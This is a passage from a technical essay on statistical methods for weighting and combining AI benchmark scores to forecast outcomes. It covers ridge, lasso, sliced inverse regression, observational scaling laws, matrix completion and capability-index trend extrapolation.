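Ridge and lasso keep the original benchmarks as predictors but penalise large weights. Ridge regression minimises the mean squared error plus k times the sum of the squared weights. This multiplies each principal component's least-squares coefficient by λ/(λ + k). With k = 0.1, the average of A and B keeps 95% of its coefficient and the difference keeps 50%, which gives an R² of 0.78. Principal component regression keeps some of these coefficients in full and sets the others to zero.

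Ridge uses the outcome to set the weights, but how much it shrinks each component depends only on that component's variance. As the penalty k grows, the weight on B rises from −1.16 and becomes positive above k = 0.44. For very large k, the two weights are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.5, as in the first partial least squares component, so ridge regression with a heavy penalty is very similar to partial least squares.

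Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which sets some of them to exactly zero. A heavy penalty removes both A and B. As the penalty falls, A enters first, and B enters with a negative weight only once the weight on A has reached 0.68. Bai and Ng note that lasso tends to keep one arbitrary predictor from a group of highly correlated ones, and that ridge usually predicts better in such cases. Most benchmark pools contain highly correlated benchmarks. The elastic net combines the two penalties so that similar predictors get similar weights.

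### Sliced inverse regression for curved relationships

All of these methods assume that the outcome changes linearly with the benchmark scores, or that the forecaster has found a transformation that makes it do so. Sliced inverse regression, which the statistician Ker-Chau Li introduced in 1991, finds directions without assuming a particular curve. The analyst:

1. Transforms the benchmark scores so that every direction has a variance of 1.
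2. Sorts the models by outcome and cuts the list into slices, for example five groups of equal size.
3. Averages the transformed scores in each slice.
4. Runs a PCA on the slice averages, and converts the leading directions back to weights on the original benchmarks.

If the average scores shift along a line from the lowest slice to the highest, that line is the direction that predicts the outcome. Because of the first step, high variance gives a direction no advantage. If A, B and the outcome follow a normal distribution, the method recovers the full least-squares direction, with weights of 0.85 and −0.53. Exponentiating the outcome would not change this direction, because slicing uses only the order of the models. This helps with outcomes such as time horizons, which can differ between models by a factor of a hundred.

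The method can miss a U-shaped relationship completely, because models at both ends of the direction fall into the same slice and their scores cancel out. Equalising the variances also magnifies the noise in low-variance directions, just as full least squares does. With 26 models and five slices, each average comes from about five models.

Economists have also extended the linear methods. Bai and Ng add the square of every series to the candidate predictors, and *Kernel Three Pass Regression Filter* (Jat and Padha, 2024) adapts the three rounds of regression to nonlinear relationships.

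### What each extra weight costs

If the predictors follow a normal distribution, a least-squares regression with p predictors, fitted to n models, has an expected squared error on new models of

σ² × (n + 1)(n − 2) / (n(n − p − 2))

Here σ² is the noise variance, the variance in the outcome that the predictors could not explain even with the true weights. The factor (n + 1)/n accounts for the error in estimating the mean, and (n − 2)/(n − p − 2) accounts for the error in estimating the slopes. With 30 models, the expected error is 1.07 times the noise variance for one index and 3.6 times for 20 benchmarks.

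The noise variance also differs between regressions, because better predictors leave less of the outcome unexplained. Suppose the forecaster has A, B and 18 other benchmarks that add nothing to the prediction, and knows the outcome for 30 models. Always guessing the mean would give an expected error of 1.03.

| Predictors | Noise variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of A and B | 0.56 | 0.60 |
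| A alone | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| A and B | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| A, B and the 18 others | 0.11 | 0.38 |

The 18 useless benchmarks more than triple the error, so the full regression does about as well as A alone. It still beats the average of A and B, because averaging discards so much information.

The formula understates overfitting for supervised methods that end with a single component, because it assumes the predictor was fixed in advance. One partial least squares component of 20 benchmarks has 20 weights, all of which depend on the same 30 outcomes. It overfits more than one fixed predictor would but less than 20 would. If the benchmarks correlate strongly, its overfitting is probably closer to that of one predictor, because chance errors in the benchmarks' 20 correlations with the outcome then mostly rise and fall together.

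### Screening outside cross-validation

Cross-validation shows this drawback only if every step that uses the outcome takes place inside it. The forecaster should set some models aside, screen the benchmarks on the rest, fit the regression, and predict the models set aside, then start again from the full list of benchmarks for the next group. If the forecaster screens once on all the models and cross-validates only the final regression, the held-out outcomes influence the choice of benchmarks.

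Screening benchmarks on the full sample before cross-validation can greatly inflate R². With 30 models and 50 independent benchmarks of pure noise, the strongest correlation with the outcome will typically be about 0.45 in absolute value, and the fifth strongest about 0.31. If the forecaster keeps the top five, reverses those that correlate negatively and averages them, the average explains about 44% of the outcome's variance in the sample. Leave-one-out cross-validation of a regression on that average lowers the R² only to between 0.3 and 0.4, although the benchmarks have no predictive value. Repeating the screening for each held-out model, using only the remaining models, would give an R² around zero or below.

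Real benchmarks correlate with each other, so there are fewer independent chances to find a false pattern. But forecasters can let the outcome influence their choices in other ways, such as trying several transformations or dropping a model that fits poorly, and cross-validation that starts after these choices cannot correct for them. Bai and Ng avoided the problem by reselecting the predictors for each month's forecast, using only data available up to that month. The equivalent for AI is to choose the benchmark weights using only models released before a certain date and test them on later models.

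### Weak factors

Screening can also help when PCA cannot estimate the relevant factor well. Most of the theory that justifies estimating factors with PCA assumes that each factor is pervasive, meaning that it affects so many predictors that its eigenvalue grows in proportion to their number (*When can weak latent factors be statistically inferred?*, 2024, citing Giglio and co-authors). *Does Principal Component Analysis Preserve the Sparsity in Sparse Weak Factor Models?* (2023) instead examines factors that affect only a small subset of predictors.

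*Supervised Mixed-Frequency Learning for Macro-Financial Forecasting When Factors are Weak* (2026) gives a ratio for judging the problem. It is the number of predictors divided by the product of the number of observations and the factor's strength, where strength is the sum of the factor's squared loadings. If this ratio does not shrink towards zero as the data grow, the estimated component can be nearly unrelated to the true factor.

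The table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos filtered, with 84 models and 133 benchmarks, gives a rough guide for AI if we ignore its missing scores. A general factor that explains 70% of the variance on every benchmark has a strength of 93 and a ratio of 0.02. A computer-use skill with loadings of 0.7 on three benchmarks has a strength of 1.5 and a ratio of about 1.1. PCA would measure the general factor well but could easily fail to distinguish the computer-use skill from noise. If the forecaster narrowed the pool to ten benchmarks that included those three, the skill's ratio would fall to 0.08.

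The economists Giglio, Xiu and Zhang proposed a method that screens repeatedly. It keeps the predictors most correlated with the outcome, extracts one component from them, subtracts that component's effect from the outcome and all the predictors, and screens again. This also fixes the weakness of single-round screening in the A and B example. The first round keeps A. After A's effect is subtracted from B and the outcome, the remainders have a correlation of −0.84, so the second round picks B, and R² reaches 0.89.

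Another method multiplies each predictor by its estimated slope on the outcome before the PCA, so that irrelevant predictors count for less. *Supervised Mixed-Frequency Learning* argues that this is not enough when the factor is weak, because even irrelevant predictors get small slopes by chance. With 26 models, a typical chance slope is about 0.2. The squared slopes of 130 irrelevant benchmarks would add up to about 5, while those of three relevant benchmarks with slopes of 0.56 would add up to less than 1. The paper therefore combines scaling with screening.

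These methods help only if some benchmarks in the pool measure the skill and there are enough models to tell a real correlation from a chance one. With 26 models, a benchmark needs a correlation of about 0.39 to be significant at the 5% level, and screening 133 benchmarks at that level would select six or seven useless ones on average.

### Evidence from economic forecasting

Economists have compared these methods for much longer than AI forecasters have. Economists often have more than a hundred monthly or quarterly series, such as interest rates, new orders and housing starts, and want to predict one of them. The standard approach is to forecast from principal components. Stock and Watson (2002), in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, gave it a theoretical basis by showing that if a few factors drive the series, these forecasts become as good as forecasts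 from the true factors once there are enough series and observations.

Adding more series does not always improve a forecast, although that result seems to favour using as many as possible. In a realistic forecasting exercise in *Are More Data Always Better for Factor Analysis?* (Boivin and Ng, 2003), factors from as few as 40 screened series often did as well as factors from all 147, or better. One reason is that a factor with predictive power may dominate a small dataset but not a larger one. Boivin and Ng also say the problem tends to arise when the parts of the series not due to the common factors correlate with each other. Benchmark pools probably have such correlations too, since they contain pairs such as OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0.

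Their screening did not look at the series they wanted to forecast. Bai and Ng's did, and their results for inflation are the most detailed comparison here. They used 132 monthly series from 1960 to 2003 and made about 400 forecasts for each horizon, always from earlier data. The figures are mean squared errors divided by those of a simple forecast from inflation's own recent values, so lower is better. The components in the middle three columns differ only in which series they come from:

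| Horizon | All 132 series | Hard thresholding | Top 30 by joint ranking | Top 30, squares allowed | Top 5, no components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| 6 months | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 12 months | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 24 months | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The joint ranking beat the full set of series at every horizon, but only by 4% to 7%. Bai and Ng give no standard errors for these ratios, so some of the gaps may be due to chance. Hard thresholding, the closest of these methods to supervised principal components, did worse than no screening at 12 and 24 months. Bai and Ng write that allowing squares was systematically best at horizons of 6 months or more, but their figures for 24 months contradict this.

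The useful predictors also depended on the horizon. Interest rates predicted inflation best one month ahead, while the money supply, housing and employment predicted it best a year ahead. For other outcomes at 12 months, Bai and Ng found that the top five series without any components gave better forecasts of personal income and retail sales, but components from the top 30 series gave better forecasts of industrial production and employment.

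Targeting did the most harm when the economy changed. For industrial production in the 1970s, the relative error was 0.25 with all the series and 0.20 with the top 30. In the 1990s, it was 1.06 with all the series and 1.42 with the top 30. Both 1990s forecasts were worse than the simple forecast, and the targeted one was much worse.

Kelly and Pruitt report that their filter significantly improved on simple forecasts of key economic aggregates, and that it predicted stock market returns unusually well from the price-dividend ratios of individual assets. But beating a forecast based on a series' own past is an easier test than beating one based on principal components.

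For Portuguese economic growth, *The Surprising Robustness of Partial Least Squares* (2024) reports a mean absolute error of 0.60 for ordinary least squares, 0.58 for ridge and 0.57 for partial least squares with one component. Adding components moved the weights closer to those of ordinary least squares and made the forecasts worse. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that favoring high-variance directions protects against noise.

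### Tests on AI data

No published test seems to compare principal component regression, partial least squares and supervised principal components on AI benchmark scores with an outside outcome such as revenue or time horizons. The closest evidence concerns individual questions. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) aimed to predict a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a small share of the questions, such as 5%.

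They use the outcome to choose the questions. The first is the question whose results carry the most information about the full score. Each later question has the highest ratio of information about the full score to overlap with the questions already chosen. A ridge regression that also includes pairs of questions then predicts the full score from the answers. Five percent of a 1,000-question benchmark is 50 predictors, so with 30 models ordinary least squares would have no unique solution and the ridge penalty is essential.

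With 30 models to learn from, this generally gave smaller errors and better rankings than methods that group similar questions or fit item response curves. It performed poorly when there were very few models. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the older methods improved a good deal when they applied the new regression to the questions those methods had chosen. Much of the gain therefore came from fitting the weights to the outcome rather than from using the outcome to choose questions.

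This is easier than forecasting revenue, because the full score is the average of the question scores and so depends on every question. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) also applies ridge regression to AI models, but its predictors are the probabilities that the models assign to a set of texts. Its predicted HellaSwag scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual scores. This supports using ridge regression on large samples of models, but doesn't show how well it would work for the 20 or 30 models with a measured time horizon.

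### Choosing between them

The number of models with a known outcome matters most. Suppose that an index with weights fixed in advance leaves 30% of the outcome's variance unexplained. The error formula gives the number of models at which a least-squares regression on separate benchmarks would match it:

| Unexplained by the separate benchmarks | 5 benchmarks | 10 benchmarks | 20 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
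| 25% | 27 models | 57 models | 117 models |
| 20% | 15 models | 30 models | 60 models |
| 10% | 9 models | 17 models | 32 models |

With 26 models, separate weights for 20 benchmarks would not improve the forecast in any of these cases, and separate weights for five would improve it in two of the three. Ridge and partial least squares should need fewer models than the table implies. Another option with few models is to keep the index as an unpenalised predictor and add the benchmark residuals as predictors with a ridge penalty. If the residuals don't help predict the outcome, a heavy penalty brings the forecast back to the one based on the index alone.

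The table also shows that a forecaster can gain more from contrasts between benchmarks when the benchmarks are more precise. With measurement noise of variance 0.1, as in the earlier example, R² falls from 0.89 to 0.65 for the full regression on A and B, from 0.64 to 0.58 for A alone, and from 0.49 to 0.47 for the first partial least squares component.

Supervised weights also depend on a stable relationship between the benchmarks and the outcome. The weight of −1.16 on B is right only if B reflects general programming skill and little else that customers want. If developers start training specifically for A, high scores on A will no longer mean the same thing, and a regression that uses the gap between A and B will lose more accuracy than one that uses their average. Screening on older models may also select benchmarks that have since saturated. A forecaster who expects such changes should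 prefer heavier penalties and fewer contrasts, and check the weights on the most recent models.

Finally, a supervised direction is fitted to one outcome and can predict others poorly. Suppose a second outcome correlates at 0.5 with A and 0.8 with B, the reverse of the original. The average of A and B has an R² of 0.44 for both outcomes. The least-squares direction for the original outcome has an R² of 0.89 for that outcome and almost zero for the second. An organisation that publishes one number for many users cannot know which outcome each of them cares about, so it has good reason to publish something like the average. Users with a single outcome and enough models can fit their own weights if the organisation also publishes the separate scores.

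## Predicting scores on other tasks from benchmark components

AI researchers have tested principal component regression mostly by predicting performance on another benchmark or task. In this method, the outcome being predicted determines only the weights on the components, not the components themselves. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) calls a curve fitted this way an observational scaling law. An ordinary scaling law relates performance to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Fitting one requires several models of different sizes from the same family, trained with the same recipe, and most families have only three to five models. Using benchmark components instead of compute lets researchers fit one curve to models from many families.

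### From eight benchmarks to a task score

Ruan and colleagues proceed in three steps:

1. Take the scores of 77 base models (models without extra training to follow instructions) from 21 families on eight benchmarks, such as MMLU, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. Run a PCA and keep three components.
2. Within each family, check that the components rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.
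3. For a target task, fit: score = σ(β₁PC₁ + β₂PC₂ + β₃PC₃ + α).

Only the third step uses the target task. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the three components together explained about 97%. These shares are high partly because the models differ so much, with training compute varying by a factor of almost 50,000. Within model families, the first component tracked log compute with an R² above 0.9, and the later components tracked it less closely.

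The prediction itself does not need compute. The second step serves to express capability in a familiar unit, the compute that Meta's Llama 2 family would have needed to reach the same level. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in advance, so we can calculate what they imply for two levels of capability:

| Task | As capable as Llama-2-7B | As capable as Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 9% | 44% |
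| GSM8K, answering directly | 6% | 17% |
| GSM8K, reasoning step by step | 17% | 61% |

According to these curves, step-by-step reasoning adds about 10 points for the weaker model and 44 for the stronger one. A researcher who tested the technique only on small models would have badly underestimated its benefit.

The later components can strongly affect predictions. For three-digit subtraction, the fitted weights on the three components were 6.0, 8.7 and 39.6. If the first component explained 80% of the variance and the third only 2%, a typical difference between models on the third would still change the prediction as much as one on the first. Ruan and colleagues tried one to four components and got the most reliable predictions with three.

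However, the weights are hard to interpret. Expressed in terms of the original benchmarks, the subtraction formula depends most on XWinograd, a multilingual test of common-sense language understanding. One more percentage point on XWinograd raises a predicted subtraction score from 50% to 58%, while one more point on MMLU raises it by about half a point. Nothing about XWinograd explains why it should matter so much for subtraction. The weight may reflect which of the weaker model families happened to be good at both.

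### Tests on stronger models

To test the curves, Ruan and colleagues fitted them to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones. They usually split the models at the training compute of Llama-2-7B, 8.4 × 10²² operations, which left 47 models for fitting and 30 for testing. For arithmetic tasks, they removed GSM8K from the inputs and lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that compute because too many of the 47 models were already close to perfect. For agent benchmarks, they had no compute figures for closed models, so they held out the top 10% of models by score on the benchmark itself. They used only the weaker models' data to run the PCA and fill gaps.

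| Target | Result on the held-out models |
|---|---|
| Four "emergent" tasks, on which small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly do well | Components much more accurate than compute or parameter count |
| AgentBench and AgentBoard | Close predictions for GPT-4 and Claude 2 |
| GSM8K with different prompting techniques | Components most accurate |
| BIG-Bench Hard with and without step-by-step reasoning | Compute also reasonable, but it missed the Phi models |

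Much of the components' advantage over compute comes from the Phi models, which Microsoft trained partly on synthetic text and which are far more capable than their compute suggests. A curve based on compute predicts their performance poorly, but their benchmark scores already reflect the better data. On the emergent tasks, Ruan and colleagues also varied the cutoff to hold out between 5% and 60% of the models. Predictions from three components had much lower overall error than those from compute or model size in seven of eight comparisons.

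There is much less evidence on agents, with only two or three held-out results. Ruan and colleagues also chose three components partly for their accuracy, so the choice is not entirely independent of the tests. As a better safeguard, they published the formulas in May 2024 and then applied them to 20 models released by September, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up reasonably well and were more accurate than those based on compute, though they were somewhat off for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning.

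When Ruan and colleagues held out the top 20% of models on AgentBench instead of the top 10%, the curve underestimated the best models. Some of this error probably comes from splitting the models by their scores on the task being predicted. Suppose that task scores are normally distributed and correlate at 0.9 with the best combination of components. The top fifth of models then averages 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, but a line fitted to the other four fifths predicts an average of only 0.90. Splitting by compute avoids most of this bias, because the models used to fit the line are not selected for scoring unexpectedly low on the task.

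### Adding model size and measurement error

Kearns proposes the structured capabilities model to fix two weaknesses of PCA, its lack of an error term and a first component that mostly reflects model size. It is a factor model with one more equation:

factor = w × log(number of parameters) + residual

Size influences the factors, and the factors influence the logit-transformed scores.

Kearns compared the versions with and without size on the 4,395 models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. CFI and RMSEA measure how well each version reproduces the correlations. Higher is better for CFI, and lower is better for RMSEA. BIC weighs fit against the number of parameters estimated, and lower is better.

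| | Factor model alone | With model size |
|---|---|---|
| CFI | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| BIC | 222,703 | 219,439 |

The ordinary factor model fits the correlations slightly better, but the structured model has the better BIC. Kearns concludes that the structured model is more parsimonious and that the dominant general factor was an artifact of size. The BIC result shows, as expected, that size carries information about the factors. The claim about the general factor is weaker, because the logit transform had already removed the dominant factor, and adding size only changed the share of the second-largest factor from 37% to 36%.

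Kearns then tested prediction by hiding one subtask at a time. The other 18 gave each model's capabilities, a regression on the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden subtask set the weights, and the top 20% served as the test. These are the average squared errors on the transformed scale:

| | Structured capabilities | Observational scaling law | Size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 subtasks | 1.16 | 1.47 | 3.56 |
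| Without "Temporal sequences" | 0.89 | 0.99 | 2.35 |

The structured model did better than the observational scaling law on 12 of the 19 subtasks, which could easily be chance. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.64 for the difference in average error, using a test that treats the two sets of errors as unrelated samples. A more sensitive test, which compares the methods subtask by subtask, gives about 0.18. A single subtask accounts for two thirds of the difference in average error. A forecaster has little reason yet to prefer either method, though these results don't prove that the two are equally good.

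Both methods beat size alone on all 19 subtasks. Splitting the data by outcome exaggerates their lead, because it hurts weak predictors most. In the earlier calculation, lowering the correlation from 0.9 to 0.6 would reduce the line's average prediction for the top fifth from 0.90 to 0.08. Still, using other benchmark scores clearly helped, and how Kearns compressed them mattered much less.

### Models that nobody has trained yet

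Ruan and colleagues left the stronger models out of the fit but used those models' benchmark scores to make the predictions. To predict how GPT-4 would do as an agent, they needed its results on MMLU, HumanEval and other tests. Their method predicts how a model that already exists will score on a new task. To predict a future model's score, a forecaster must first predict its components, and any error in them carries over to the score. Suppose the forecaster expects a model as capable as Llama-2-70B, but it turns out to match a Llama 2 model trained with three times as much compute. Even if the curve were exactly right, the model would score 67% on unscrambling words instead of the predicted 44%.

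Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, address this by estimating skills and their growth together. For each family and skill,

skill = a + b₁ log s + b₂ log t + b₃ (log s)(log t)

where s is the number of parameters and t the number of tokens (pieces of text) used in training. The constant a differs between families and absorbs whatever makes one recipe more efficient than another. The other coefficients are the same for all families. Each benchmark score is then an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the skills.

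Sharing coefficients allows a new family to be fitted using scores from a single small model. A separate constant and slope for each of 12 benchmarks would mean 24 unknowns, but one model provides only 12 scores. The new family adds three unknowns if the benchmarks are reduced to three skills.

Maia Polo and colleagues collected data on 30 model families, left out one family at a time except for its smallest model, and predicted the scores of its larger models. *Sloth* often had smaller errors than curves based on compute, including a version that first predicts principal components from compute. But its errors were similar to or lower than those of a variant that uses model size and training tokens without shared skills. Compressing the benchmarks into shared skills therefore did not reduce accuracy, but it may not be the main reason *Sloth* often beat the compute-based curves. The variant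 also treats model size and training data separately, which those curves cannot do.

Maia Polo and colleagues also predicted Llama-3-70B's score on HumanEval from its size and training data, without using any of its own results, and reported decent accuracy. For AgentBench, they had to drop the separate constant for each model family to avoid overfitting. In most cases, the method still needs one existing model from the family. It also needs the planned size and amount of training data, which outsiders rarely know for leading closed models.

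### Filling in a sparse table

Ruan and colleagues had to fill less than 1% of their table. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's filtered table, 77% of the cells are empty, so almost no set of input benchmarks has scores for every model. Their program, BenchPress, does not separate input benchmarks from a target benchmark. It gives each model two numbers and each benchmark two weights, and approximates the logit of each score by the weighted sum of the model's numbers. To fit these values, BenchPress alternates between two kinds of regression. It first holds the weights fixed and finds the two numbers that best match each model's known scores, then holds those numbers fixed and finds the best weights for each benchmark. It repeats these steps until the values settle, then uses the weighted sums to estimate the score in every empty cell.

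This is close to an item response model with two abilities. The target benchmark's known scores help to determine the two directions, but as only one column among 133. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two dimensions because that number best predicted hidden scores, and they picked the method from 84 combinations of transformations and algorithms. Their errors, in percentage points, were:

| Test | Median absolute error |
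|---|---|
| Scores hidden from the table | 4.6 |
| The rest of a model's scores, from up to five chosen benchmarks | 3.93 |
| The same, from five cheaper benchmarks | 4.55 |
| 27 newly released models, each from five scores and older data | 4.83 |

The last test is the most relevant to forecasting, because the program had no data from after each model's release. Its error is barely larger than the first test's, which suggests the two directions remained useful for new models. The 3.93 is probably a little optimistic, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos used the same table to select the five benchmarks.

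A median error of 4 or 5 points is close to the noise in public scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that scores can differ by 1 to 3 points between repeated runs and by more than 5 between different testing software. But half of the predictions miss by more than the median error, and many leading models are within 5 points of each other on a given test. The completed table preserved 92.1% of pairwise rankings on the same benchmark when a five-point margin was allowed. The table can show roughly where a model ranks, but not which of two models with similar scores is ahead.

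Another test on the same data is less favourable. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) evaluates MatrixFormer, a neural network trained on artificial tables to fill gaps in real ones. With 15 benchmarks selected as inputs, its root mean squared error on the BenchPress table was 0.907, compared with 1.179 for kernel ridge regression, a more flexible form of ridge regression. On a table merged from nine collections, the errors were 0.608 for MatrixFormer and 0.717 for kernel ridge. Kernel ridge was hardly better on either table than guessing each benchmark's mean. Relative to that guess, MatrixFormer's R² would be roughly 0.4 on the BenchPress table and 0.3 on the merged one.

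These figures are consistent with a median error below 5 points. Squaring the errors gives most of the weight to the worst predictions, whose size doesn't affect the median, and many models lacked scores on some of the 15 inputs. A forecaster should therefore look at the large errors as well as the median.

Low-rank methods can also combine users' votes. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (2026) fits ratings to pairwise comparisons of models in several task categories. Three components accounted for about 95% of the total squared size of the fitted ratings. Sharing information across categories added a small bias but made the ratings much less noisy when only 20% of the comparisons were available.

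### Where the predictions break down

Predictions should be worst for tasks unlike the inputs, and Kearns's results on individual subtasks support this. "Penguins in a table", which asks about facts in a short list, has a rank correlation of 0.93 with a similar subtask about coloured objects, and the observational scaling law predicted it with a test error of 0.09. "Web of lies", a chain of statements about who is telling the truth, has a correlation of only 0.11 with one of the other subtasks, and its test error was 5.50. Its error on the weaker models was just 0.53, no worse than for many other subtasks, so the large test error could not be foreseen from the fit. Ruan and colleagues had a milder failure on a task of transcribing text into phonetic symbols, where the curve missed the actual trend, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks covered the skill.

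New training methods cause prediction errors mainly when they change the inputs or the target but not both, whereas better data improved both for Phi. In the subtraction formula, 10 extra points on HumanEval raise a predicted score from 50% to 88%, but a developer could gain those points by training on similar programming exercises without improving the model's arithmetic. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for test questions in the training data.

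Post-training can also change a skill more than scale does. Maia Polo and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised the "instruction following" skill in every model family they show, and by much more than differences in size and training data did. Ruan and colleagues ran a separate PCA for instruction-tuned models but did not test fine-tuning or heavy use of computation while answering, so their results provide little evidence about the reasoning models that followed. BenchPress does include reasoning models, and the test on 27 new releases is the best evidence that prediction from a few scores still works for such models.

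Closed models create a different problem, because their developers publish few scores and choose which ones. Ruan and colleagues had no HellaSwag or Winogrande result for Claude 2, so they estimated both. For two versions of GPT-4, every input listed was the same except HumanEval, which they could run themselves, so the components captured little of any difference between the versions. BenchPress can work with whatever scores exist, but its table includes only models with at least 15 scores. The test with five known scores therefore probably used models that evaluators eventually tested widely. For a model with only five scores in total, all chosen by its developer, the error is likely to be larger and the predictions too high.

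## Extrapolating an index and converting it into outcomes

Models two or three years away have no benchmark scores yet, so forecasters usually take two steps. They extend the trend of an index against release dates, then convert the predicted index value into an outcome, such as a time horizon or revenue, using the relationship between the index and that outcome in past models. Either step can fail while the other works, so it helps to check them separately.

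### The trend before and after 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models that set new records on the original index from 2023 to late 2025. The record rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or 13 points on the published scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The slope depended little on the choice of benchmarks, with a median of 0.54 over 100 refits that each left out a random subset of them. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 had a larger effect, lowering the slope to 0.42.

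A trend line with one bend rises by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. A forecaster who extended the earlier slope for one more year would have ended up 0.34 units too low. In a backtest, Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They deliberately chose the least favourable date, just before the first reasoning models. Every model that set a record after that was a reasoning model.

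Later data show much the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates a pace of about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. When it splits the models by type instead, the record score rises by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 among the others.

The bend in April 2024 came five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. One possible reason is that the fitted line can change slope but cannot jump. OpenAI's o1-mini has an ECI of 136.6, about 4 points above the best non-reasoning model released that month. If a trend rises 6 points a year, jumps by 4 points, and then rises 14 points a year, the later line, extended backward, meets the earlier one half a year before the jump. The fit would then place the bend in March 2024 even if the trend had not changed until September.

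However, Epoch AI's table suggests that progress sped up earlier, among non-reasoning models. Their record score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in the next 11 months. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval more than 9 points wide, so the slow start may partly be an error in that score. Still, reasoning probably doesn't explain all of the speedup, which makes it harder to judge how long the faster pace will last.

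### Which curve to extend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It repeatedly fits each curve to the earlier data and checks its predictions for the next six months. It does this for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. On the first three, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep.

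A single straight line did best on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. Developers can easily train models on such tasks, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

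Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two straight lines, and a six-month test can hardly distinguish the curves from the lines. If an index is rising by 14 points a year, a straight line and a curve whose slope grows by 30% a year differ by half a point after six months, but by about 9 points after two years.

A straight line also ignores what drives the trend. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone, with no growth in training compute, would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year. Their estimates range from 0.1 to 0.5, so the figure is only a rough guide for a forecaster who expects compute to stop growing. AI systems that speed up AI research could instead make the trend steeper.

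### Detecting an acceleration early

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their index could reveal a new acceleration soon after it begins. They simulated models whose pace of improvement suddenly increases and gave each one scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They fitted the index and a line with one bend, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope was sufficiently steeper than the first. When all models sped up and noise was moderate, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long.

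The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If a forecaster thought there was a 10% chance that progress had just accelerated, an alarm would raise that probability only to 23%, even if the method never missed a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method only as a prompt to look for other evidence.

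On the real data, the detector missed the change in 2024 because the ratio was 1.95, just below the threshold of 2. The simulation is also an easier test than real data in one respect, because it generates scores from the same S-shaped curves that the index assumes.

### The record in late 2026

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record with an ECI of 174. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. A straight line through the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's table, which ends with Claude Fable 5 in June, would have predicted about 168 for 9 November. Fable 5.2 is therefore about 6 points, or five months, ahead of the trend. None of the 13 earlier models is much more than 2 points from the line.

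This is a notable departure, but Bogaart and colleagues stress that it is a single data point. Scores at the top are also uncertain, with a 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, for example, of 159.3 to 165.8. Clipping perfect scores may also have affected the result. Switching to the Bayesian version of the ECI explains little of the gap, since it moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

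The Bayesian version makes it easier to judge whether a new record is real. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 99% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI and reports the trend in the system cards it publishes with new models. According to Globaia's summary, METR used this version to assess whether AI research at Anthropic is accelerating, and published the assessment on 5 November 2026. METR's figure was higher than the one in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months and considered the risk of even faster acceleration significant.

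Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If an analyst dates older models by their public release but a new, unreleased model by the end of its training, the trend also looks steeper than it is. At 14 points a year, a three-month difference puts the newest model 3.5 points too high for its date. A developer's own index might also include tests that the developer uses to guide training, and its models would improve faster on those tests than on others.

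### Whether the index has a natural unit

All these claims about pace assume that a point means the same everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI accepts that the slope has no meaning by itself, but maintains that a change in slope shows faster or slower progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that even this inference depends on the assumed curves.

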